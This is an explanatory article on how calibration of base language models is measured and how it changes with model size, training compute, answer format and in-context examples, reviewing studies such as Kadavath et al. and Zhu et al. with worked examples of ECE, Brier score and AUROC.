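# How model size, training compute and in-context examples change the calibration of base language models

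## What does it mean for a base model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events occur. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, its forecasts are calibrated at 70%. Language models also produce probabilities, so researchers can test whether answers to which a model assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. They can also test whether the match improves as models get bigger, train for longer, or see solved examples before the question. This matters in practice, for example, when a hospital wants a doctor to review every automated diagnosis with less than a 90% chance of being right, because the hospital needs those probabilities to be accurate.

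### Base models, checkpoints and prompts

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters. Pretraining adjusts the parameters on a very large body of text to lower the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

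A base model has had only this training. A post-trained model, such as a familiar chatbot, has been trained further to follow instructions or to earn a reward. This further training can affect calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) turned their own base models into assistants by training them further on human feedback. The assistants looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers flattened their probabilities with one fixed adjustment.

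Most of that paper concerns the base models, which had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters and were each trained on 850 billion tokens. A common estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, training the largest model took about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, 65 times as many as the smallest.

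Developers also save copies of a model during pretraining, called checkpoints, which let researchers compare the model with its earlier states. Pythia, a family of base models built for research, comes in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints per size. Every size was trained on the same text in the same order. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used Pythia to study how model size and training time affect calibration.

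Adding examples to the prompt, the text a model receives, requires no training. It changes the text that conditions the next token but not the model's parameters. A k-shot prompt places k solved questions before the one to answer, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

### From a definition to a number

Confidence, in most of this work, means the probability a model gives to the answer it ranks first. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that later studies of language models took over. A model is perfectly calibrated if

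P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct, and underconfident where its confidence is below that share. Researchers cannot check the equation directly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test may contain only one answer at exactly 0.7312. They instead sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace this practice to a 1920 meteorological table that listed how often it rained on days with a forecast chance of rain between 10% and 20%.

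A reliability diagram groups a model's answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's points fall below it, and an underconfident model's rise above it. The basic diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few answers.

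Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N answers in all and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its confidence is 0.9 on five of them, and it gets four of those right. Its confidence is 0.5 on the other five, and it gets three of those right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
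|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 (overconfident) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 (underconfident) |

Each group holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)².

For the ten answers the sum is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.10, so the score is 0.21. Lower is better on both measures, but they measure different things. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) explains. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, here 0.01. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy, also 0.01 here, since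 0.8 and 0.6 are each 0.1 from 0.7. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

### Calibrated but useless

A model that gives 25% to its answer on every four-option question and is right 25% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because its confidence equals its accuracy. But its accuracy is no better than chance, and its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones because it is the same for both.

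This model lacks discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones by confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. A perfect score is 1, and the guessing model scores 0.5, which is chance level. The ten-answer example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62.

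At any level of accuracy, a model can have zero ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the ten-answer example gave 70% to every answer, it would still get seven of the ten right, but its ECE would fall from 0.1 to zero and its AUROC would fall to 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that replacing every top probability with the model's overall accuracy reduces ECE to zero but removes all information about individual cases.

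The Brier score penalises this loss of information, but it can also make a less accurate model look better. The guessing model scores 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, which is nominally better than the 0.21 of a model that was right 70% of the time. This happens because the score's uncertainty term shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect in their base models on programming problems. The small models' programs almost always failed, so a low probability of success was a safe prediction, and Brier scores did not improve with size. ECE also depends on accuracy, in ways that complicate any claim about how calibration changes with scale.

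### Four ways to read confidence from a base model

A model's confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice tests. The prompt lists the options under letters and ends where the answer should begin, so the model's confidence is the probability it gives the most likely letter as the next token. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence this way with five solved examples on MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the prompt must show the options. Otherwise, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability although both are correct.

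Researchers can also measure calibration on next-token predictions, without using questions. Zhu and colleagues picked random positions in ordinary text and counted the token their model generated at each one as correct if it matched the original. In a second version, they tested only the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia passages, to probe factual knowledge. Next-token prediction is the closest of these tests to pretraining, and theory gives a reason to expect calibration there, since expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. However, this method counts a sensible word as an error if the author used a different one.

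To measure P(True), or self-evaluation, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and that answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Unlike the confidence defined above, it applies to any proposed answer, including one the model ranks low, so it can fall well under 50%. In a variant, the prompt also includes several other answers the model produced to the same question, for comparison.

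For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", however they are worded, the semantic confidence is 35/50, or 0.7, and the model counts as right if Paris is the correct answer. A second, post-trained model judged which answers meant the same, except in mathematics, where comparing final answers was usually enough. Errors in that judgement would affect the base model's measured confidence.

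A calibration result for one measure of confidence may not hold for another, because the measures give the probabilities of different events. A model asked for the capital of France might begin its answer with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's" 30% and "The" 30%, and name Paris in nearly every completed answer. Its top next-token probability is then 0.4 and its semantic confidence is close to 1. The probability of an option letter reflects only the weight the model gives that answer relative to the others listed. A model can put 90% on the least implausible of four options and still give that answer a low P(True) when it is presented alone. This difference matters for the question of scale because several multiple-choice studies report better calibration in larger base models, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for semantic confidence.

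### How the choice of measure moves the result

Two studies can measure confidence in the same way and still report different calibration errors for the same model if they bin its predictions differently. Zhu and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. On a four-option question, the top probability cannot be below 0.25 if the four sum to one, so the lowest two equal-width bins are always empty, and most of a strong model's answers fall in the highest. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for equal-count bins because sparse bins give erratic accuracies.

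The number of bins also affects the measured error. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which does not concern a base model, the same predictions had an ECE of 0.133 with five equal-width bins and 0.156 with twenty, though the unadjusted model was worse than both corrected versions under every binning rule. Rankings were less stable in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, where Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) ranked several correction methods on an image classifier while varying the number of bins from 10 to 50. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 for equal-count measures and 0.37 for equal-width ones, where 1 would mean identical orders. A large difference between two models will probably remain when the bins change, but a small one may not.

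Wide bins can also hide errors. If all ten answers from the example above go into one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7 and ECE is zero, because the overconfident half cancels the underconfident half. Bin edges can cause the opposite problem, making ECE large after a tiny change in confidence. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on the right answers and falls to 0.499 on the wrong ones, a bin edge at 0.5 puts the two groups in separate bins, with accuracies of 1 and 0. ECE then rises to 0.499, although each confidence changed by only 0.001.

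Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed SmoothECE, which has no bin edges. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence, with weights that decline smoothly for answers further from that level. It then averages the absolute values of the results. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights decline. In the example just given, neighbouring errors cancel and the score stays near zero. On one dataset, Błasiok and Nakkiran obtained 0.161 with fifteen bins and 0.138 with SmoothECE. Nakkiran and colleagues used SmoothECE with a bandwidth of 0.05 for their semantic results, so their error figures cannot be compared directly with those from ten-bin studies.

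Another choice is whether to score only the top answer or every option. Suppose a model always assigns a probability of 0.7 to its first choice and 0.1 to each of three others, and the first choice is right 60% of the time. The top-answer error is 0.1. Each remaining option is right 13.3% of the time on average, a gap of 0.033, so the average error over all four options is 0.05. Kadavath and colleagues drew their multiple-choice calibration curves from all options but computed ECE from top answers alone, which they note gives a larger error.

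Small samples push ECE upwards, because a chance deviation in either direction counts as error. If a perfectly calibrated model has confidence close to 50% on every question, and 250 questions are split into ten bins of 25, accuracy in each bin will differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points on average. The measured ECE will be around 0.08, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 questions, it drops to about 0.013. Equal-count bins reduced this kind of bias but did not remove it in the simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), which used data modelled on image classifiers. Semantic confidence adds more noise because each confidence is itself an estimate. With 50 samples, the estimate of a true share of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. A difference of 0.01 in ECE between two model sizes or checkpoints, measured on a few hundred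 questions, could easily be due to chance.

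## Are larger base models better calibrated when the answer options are given?

Kadavath and colleagues, whose 2022 study examined this question most closely, found that their larger base models were better calibrated than their smaller ones on almost every set of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Tests of newer base models give weaker evidence that size helps. The small models are already fairly well calibrated, and the differences between sizes are often too small to distinguish from chance.

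### The opposite result for image classifiers

Earlier evidence had suggested that size makes calibration worse. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that large modern image classifiers such as ResNet were less well calibrated than LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. If language models behaved the same way, larger ones would give less reliable probabilities than smaller ones.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found the reverse for question-answering models. They tested T5 and UnifiedQA, each at 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Neither is strictly a base model, because T5 learned to fill in missing tokens in web text rather than to continue a text, and UnifiedQA is T5 with further supervised training on question-answering datasets. They calculated the confidence in each candidate answer by dividing the probability of its full text by the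 total for all the candidates, and they computed ECE over every candidate.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, 3B | ECE, 3B | Accuracy, 11B | ECE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Several multiple-choice sets | 31.3% | 0.231 | 35.9% | 0.206 |
| T5 | MMLU | 26.8% | 0.248 | 27.4% | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA | Several multiple-choice sets | 76.9% | 0.095 | 81.6% | 0.067 |
| UnifiedQA | MMLU | 43.7% | 0.222 | 47.9% | 0.175 |

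The larger version had lower calibration error in all four comparisons. The T5 rows are weak evidence because both sizes scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. At that level, ECE mostly measures how confident a model is in its guesses. The UnifiedQA rows are more informative about models that can answer the questions, but they reflect supervised training as well as size.

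Jiang and colleagues suggested that language models differ from image classifiers because they have more training data. A large classifier trained on a small set of labelled photographs soon runs out of data, while a language model has far more text than it can absorb, so extra parameters help it model the text and store facts. None of their experiments isolated this cause. Even the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was still poorly calibrated on MMLU, with a calibration error of 0.175.

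### Letters in place of wording

Part of that error came from how Jiang and colleagues measured the models' confidence. Their prompts listed the options with letters, but they scored the words of the answer instead of the letter. In one question about how to describe a character who has practised for months for a driving test, the model gave the right option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When the researchers reworded it as "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94. Further fine-tuning had already lowered the ECE of one 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model on MMLU, and adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases reduced it again, from 0.144 to 0.122.

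Having the model answer with a letter avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues used prompts that give the question, then the choices marked (A), (B) and (C), and then the word "Answer:". If (B) is George Washington, different ways of writing the name no longer split the probability, because the model would answer (B) for any of them. Each letter is also a single token, so a long answer doesn't lose probability merely by having more words to predict.

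Kadavath and colleagues found that models were less well calibrated when they had to write out the option they picked than when they answered with its letter, even though both formats listed the options. Writing out the option is the default format in BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks from a research collaboration. Kadavath and colleagues chose the letter format after trying several, so their conclusions about size apply to a favourable way of asking.

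They say earlier work on DeepMind's Gopher led them to run these experiments. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) gave this 280-billion-parameter base model five solved examples and then MMLU questions with lettered options. It got 60.0% right, and they described its predictions as calibrated. But their plot has one point for each topic, so overconfident and underconfident answers within a topic could cancel out.

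Gopher also belongs to a family of six base models, starting at 44 million parameters, but the calibration plot covers only the largest. The smaller models would have been a poor test of the trend anyway, because a model that scores close to chance can be calibrated without knowing the answers. On clinical knowledge, for example, the 7.1-billion-parameter model answered 30.6% of questions correctly, while Gopher answered 67.2% correctly.

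### Four sizes on the same questions

Kadavath and colleagues made the comparison that the Gopher study lacked by running four base models, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench. ECE fell as model size rose, and the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the options were right. The trend looked much the same with a root-mean-square version of ECE, which gives more weight to large gaps between probability and accuracy. They plotted these results but gave no table of values, so the direction of the trend is better documented than its size.

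Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced BIG-bench in 2022, had already analysed the calibration of a wide range of language models on it. Kadavath and colleagues report that calibration improved with size in that study too. The two studies share many questions but tested different models, so the trend is less likely to be peculiar to one developer's training.

The pattern also appeared outside BIG-bench. Besides MMLU, Kadavath and colleagues tested three sets of questions that are hard in different ways:

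- TruthfulQA asks about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs.
- QuALITY asks about long passages.
- LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

Large models were well calibrated on all of the datasets. LogiQA is the most informative case because the models found it difficult, so they couldn't have been well calibrated just by getting nearly everything right with high confidence. They had to assign lower probabilities to their answers on the questions they were likely to get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues also saw no decline in calibration with size on TruthfulQA when the options were listed, even though a larger model might absorb popular errors more thoroughly.

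This result may not generalize, because it comes from only four model sizes, all from one company. All four models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones also used more training compute, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of compute. Accuracy also rose with size, which is another possible explanation, although Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across individual BIG-bench tasks.

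Pooling tasks can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model gives each of its answers 80% confidence on two tasks of equal length, and gets 70% right on the first and 90% on the second. It would look perfectly calibrated on the pooled results, although its confidence is 10 percentage points too high on the first task and 10 too low on the second. Kadavath and colleagues plotted some tasks separately and found fairly poor calibration on several of them.

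### Judging an option on its own

Good calibration on lettered options requires less knowledge than it may seem to, because the model only compares the listed answers. If the list left out the right answer, the model would still have to divide its probability among the wrong ones.

To test whether their models could recognise that situation, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which became the right answer wherever the option it replaced had been right. The change greatly reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration worse. Calibration on option (D) alone was also much worse after the replacement. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing "none of the above".

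Suppose (D), "none of the above", is right on a quarter of the questions, but a model gives it an average probability of 5%. The model then underestimates (D) by 20 percentage points and overestimates the other options by the same total. The bias remained with five solved examples in the prompt, and twenty did no better, even though the examples showed that "none of the above" was sometimes right. Larger models still did not reliably recognize when every listed answer was wrong. The replacement may have made some questions ambiguous, but Kadavath and colleagues judged that the new version made sense for the vast majority of MMLU.

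They had more success asking about one proposed answer at a time. From each BIG-bench question they made two new ones, one proposing the right answer and the other a random wrong answer. The new prompt left out the other options and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. In this format, more capable models were both more accurate and better calibrated. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated across most of the range but overconfident near the extremes. When it rated a proposal almost certainly true or almost certainly false, it was wrong more often than its probabilities implied.

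The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. In the True or False task, the model chose between two letters shown in the prompt, and exactly half of the proposals were true. "None of the above" required the model to reject every concrete answer and pick an option with no content of its own. The random wrong answers in the True or False task may also have been easy to reject. Models were worse at judging proposals they had generated themselves, since they already assigned those answers substantial probability.

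### One pretrained GPT-4

People often cite GPT-4 as evidence that very large base models are calibrated. OpenAI published its measurements in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice benchmarks but became less so after reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, an entry in Calibration Ledger, an online catalogue of calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report when it describes base models in general as reasonably well calibrated on such questions.

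This result comes from one model at one size, so it can't establish a trend by itself. It shows that a very capable base model can be well calibrated, which agrees with the trend Kadavath and colleagues reported.

At high confidence, GPT-4 was better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on medical licensing questions, but the difference may owe as much to changes in post-training as to size. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The comparison labels the models only as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

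### Newer open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested a smaller and a larger base model from each of three families on MMLU, without solved examples. They measured confidence in each option in four ways. They used the probability of the option's letter and P(True), for which they proposed each option in turn and asked the model whether it was correct. They also asked the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the letter and P(True) results for the base models only.

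| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, letters | Brier, letters | ECE, P(True) | Brier, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

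With letters, the larger model has slightly lower ECE in the Llama and Qwen families and clearly higher ECE in the Gemma family. The sample was probably too small to show that the effect of size differs between families. All six accuracies correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 285, which is five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. On 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence spread evenly between 0.3 and 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.05 by chance alone, using bins 0.1 wide. Both Qwen models score below that. The Llama difference of 0.009 is very weak evidence of an effect, and even the increase of 0.041 for Gemma could be partly due to chance.

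It is also unclear whether these letter scores cover all four options or only the top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four, but their figures for post-trained models are consistent with scoring only the top answer. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that accuracy that always put all its probability on one option would have a Brier score of 0.21 averaged over the four options and 0.42 on its top answer. If the letter scores for base models also cover only the top answer, their ECE is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' version, though the bins still differ.

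P(True) separates the sizes more clearly in one family, Llama, whose ECE drops from 0.191 at 8 billion parameters to 0.027 at 70 billion, far too much for chance to explain. Qwen improves a little. Gemma again appears to get worse, but the smaller model's P(True), despite its low ECE, was about as useful as always answering 25%. Because one proposal in four is correct, that constant answer would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875, and the smaller model's Brier score is 0.188.

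The trend in letter scores may be weaker because small models are now more capable. Qwen3 4B got 68% of its MMLU questions right without examples, while Gopher, with seventy times as many parameters, got 60% with five examples. Kadavath and colleagues linked calibration to "model size and capability", which rose together in their model family. In current families, even the smaller models can answer many of the questions, so there is less room for calibration to improve.

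Parameter counts have also become harder to compare. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, note that Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 3 billion, so it does less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, although it is more than seven times as large.

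Tao and colleagues also compared more sizes within one family, the Qwen3 base models, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Calibration error fell with each increase in model size.

| Qwen3 base model | ECE |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.546 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 |
| 4B | 0.324 |
| 8B | 0.310 |
| 14B | 0.270 |
| 30B (mixture of experts) | 0.253 |

These differences are too large and too regular to be sampling noise. However, Tao and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, which contained a short explanation, an answer and a stated confidence, rather than as the probability of the answer letter. Fluent, predictable wording raises this mean even when the final answer is wrong. If the mean stays high at every model size, ECE will fall as larger models get more questions right, even if the way they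 express doubt doesn't change.

The smallest models also had trouble following the required format. Tao and colleagues discarded responses they could not parse, which removed up to 5,000 of the 12,032 questions for Qwen3 0.6B. The trend agrees with the one Kadavath and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence about lettered options than its regularity suggests, because the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model has an ECE of 0.25 on this test and 0.04 in the letter test on MMLU. That difference is larger than the one between Qwen3 4B and 30B on either test.

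## On which tasks do small base models stay badly calibrated?

Small base models can be well calibrated when they predict the next token of ordinary text, but they are less reliable when they have to recall a fact, pick a lettered option or judge one of their own answers. Most of the multiple-choice tests described so far couldn't show this contrast because they included no very small models. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, left out models below 800 million parameters because those did poorly on many of the tests. Zhu and colleagues were an exception and tested models as small as 70 million parameters.

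### Eight sizes, three tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on MMLU with five solved examples and on their two next-token tests, each with 100,000 samples. The ordinary text came from the held-out development and test sets of the Pile, the English collection that Pythia was trained on. The names came from T-REx, a set of labelled Wikipedia passages.

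On ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every model size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the test is the same task as pretraining, and because the training text is so large and varied that a model can hardly become overconfident about common wording.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to correct the next-token probabilities of 45 public models, ten of them Pythia base models. One correction adjusted the top token's probability by a fixed rule. The researchers fitted the rule on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. If a model were regularly overconfident, this rule would lower its log loss, but the reductions were below 0.34%. That doesn't prove the remaining calibration error is small, because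 a more flexible correction might have lowered the loss further.

A small model can be calibrated on next-token prediction and still predict poorly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model would be fully calibrated even if it ignored the context and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language.

Size mattered much more for the names in T-REx, where larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, every Pythia model's accuracy was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but ECE fell with each increase in size.

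The MMLU result is possible because the larger models were less confident. Suppose two models each get 26% of the questions right, and both are overconfident at every level of confidence. If the first has an average confidence of 0.50, its ECE is 0.24. If the second has an average confidence of 0.30, its ECE is only 0.04, even though its accuracy is the same. In Zhu and colleagues' plots, the models' confidence falls into a narrower and lower range as size increases. They suggest that the larger models might be more aware of their own limits, though they still couldn't answer the questions. But low ECE at chance accuracy may not be any kind of self-knowledge, and the way small models handle option letters is a simpler explanation.

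Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more families of base models, LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and OPT, and on FLAN-T5, which is post-trained to follow instructions. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but some LLaMA models broke the pattern. Zhu and colleagues concluded that something other than size can affect the trend, and that a firmer answer would need families with more closely spaced sizes. LLaMA-2 has only three sizes, and three unrelated ECE values would fall steadily with size one time in six by chance. The eight Pythia sizes are stronger evidence, because ECE would almost never fall steadily across all eight by chance.

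### Facts that a small model has not stored

Small models are calibrated on ordinary text but not on names in Wikipedia, although both tasks are next-token prediction. Both results can hold because ECE on ordinary text averages over every kind of token. Grammar and common phrases dominate that average, so a large error on rare facts can go unnoticed. For example, if 5% of tokens begin a name and a model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those, they add at most 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 to its overall ECE.

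The error most likely arises because small models can store fewer facts. A small model can learn that a city usually follows "was born in" without storing where each person was born. It could still be well calibrated if it spread its probability over many cities, but it becomes overconfident if it gives a familiar city more probability than the facts justify. Pretraining penalises that mistake, but any one obscure person appears so rarely in the text that the penalty has little effect on the model's parameters. Larger models can store more individual facts, which would explain why their accuracy and calibration improved together. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by separating common names from rare ones.

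Part of the error may also come from how the test selects its questions. It uses only positions where a name comes next, but the model's input doesn't include that information. Suppose a model gives "a" a probability of 0.5 after "He moved to", and "a" follows half of the time in all text. The model is then perfectly calibrated at that point. But a test that keeps only the passages where a name follows will always count "a" as wrong, so the model will have a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of zero. Larger models may be less affected if they are better at predicting when a name will follow. The improvement on T-REx could then reflect better use of context as well as better recall of facts.

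### Letters without their contents

MMLU is also difficult because a model has to predict the right answer and then match it to the right letter, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call this matching ability symbol binding, and they found that even GPT-3, a large base model, could lack it. On one question, GPT-3 gave the most probability to "A" when A was pizza, and again when they reversed the options and A was French beans.

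Robinson and colleagues took 100 science questions with four options and presented each one with its options in all 24 orders. They counted how often a model chose its most common option, whatever letter that option had. A model that always answers "A" scores 25%, because each option is labelled A in 6 of the 24 orders. The base model GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored close to that. GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as two models developed from it by further training. GPT-3 also beat Jurassic-1, which is slightly larger, so size isn't the only influence.

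A model can know the answer and still fail to give the right letter. With five solved examples, GPT-3 got 41.4% of these science questions right when it had to give a letter. Its score rose to 57.4% when Robinson and colleagues left out the list of options and compared the probabilities of the answers' wording, adjusted for how likely each wording was without the question.

A model that cannot use the answer letters properly may favour one of them. According to *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), GPT-2 was right almost every time the correct option was A and almost never otherwise. How much this hurts calibration depends on how strong the preference is. If a model gives A a probability of 0.70 on every question, and A is right a quarter of the time, its ECE is 0.45. If it gives A only 0.28 and each other letter 0.24, it still answers "A" every time, but its ECE is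 0.03.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured how this preference varies with size. They grouped MMLU questions by whether the right answer was A, B, C or D, and calculated the percentage of each group that a model got right. The standard deviation of these four percentages is zero for a model that does equally well on every letter and about 43 for one that always answers "A". The table gives their results for base models given no solved examples. Average confidence is the mean probability a model gave its top letter, measured on 95% of the questions.

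| Base model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Unevenness across letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.7% | 0.314 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 34.6% | 0.453 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 0.497 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 56.9% | 0.514 | 8.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.8% | 0.362 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.8% | 0.459 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 0.612 | 4.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 24.7% | 0.319 | 24.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 0.556 | 6.7 |

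In each family, the largest model is less than half as uneven as the smallest. With five solved examples, the number Zhu and colleagues used, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Llama 2 models still scored above 12, while the largest in each family scored below 2.

A model can be uneven across answer letters without being overconfident on average. LLaMA 13B was barely more accurate than LLaMA 7B but much more confident, an irregularity that could make a family depart from a smooth trend. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.11, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap. Llama 2 7B was even more uneven across letters, yet its average confidence almost equalled its accuracy. Overconfidence on some questions may have offset underconfidence on others.

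The letters cause much of the problem, though the order of the options matters too. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and compared the likelihood of each option's wording, the unevenness of LLaMA 13B dropped from 17.4 to 2.6. For LLaMA 30B it fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and for Llama 2 13B it rose slightly. The preferred letter also varied between models trained on the same data, so the data alone can't explain which letter a model favours.

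Some of the decline with size in the table probably comes from larger models' greater knowledge, because high confidence in one answer can outweigh a mild preference for another letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, avoided this complication by using questions without a right answer. They gave 43 models, including the base models GPT-2 and Pythia, 25 questions from a US census survey on topics such as a person's sex and health insurance. They varied the order of the options and measured how far the probability of "A" was above or below an even split. Every model favoured or avoided "A" substantially. The preference for "A" was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter whichever option it stood for.

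Small models may favour "A" because it is also a common word at the start of English sentences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by relabelling option B as "I", which starts sentences even more often, and the small models switched to favouring "I". Labels such as R, S and N made the preference for particular letters somewhat less common, but models of all sizes then relied more on an option's position.

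These survey results suggest another reason why confidence on MMLU shrank in the larger Pythia models. In the original option order, larger base models spread their probability more evenly over the letters, both on a question that divides the population almost equally, such as a person's sex, and on one that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether the person gave birth in the past year. A weaker preference for one letter would produce this pattern regardless of the question. On MMLU, it would lower both confidence and ECE while leaving accuracy near chance, as Zhu and colleagues observed. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether larger models are better at recognising what they don't know.

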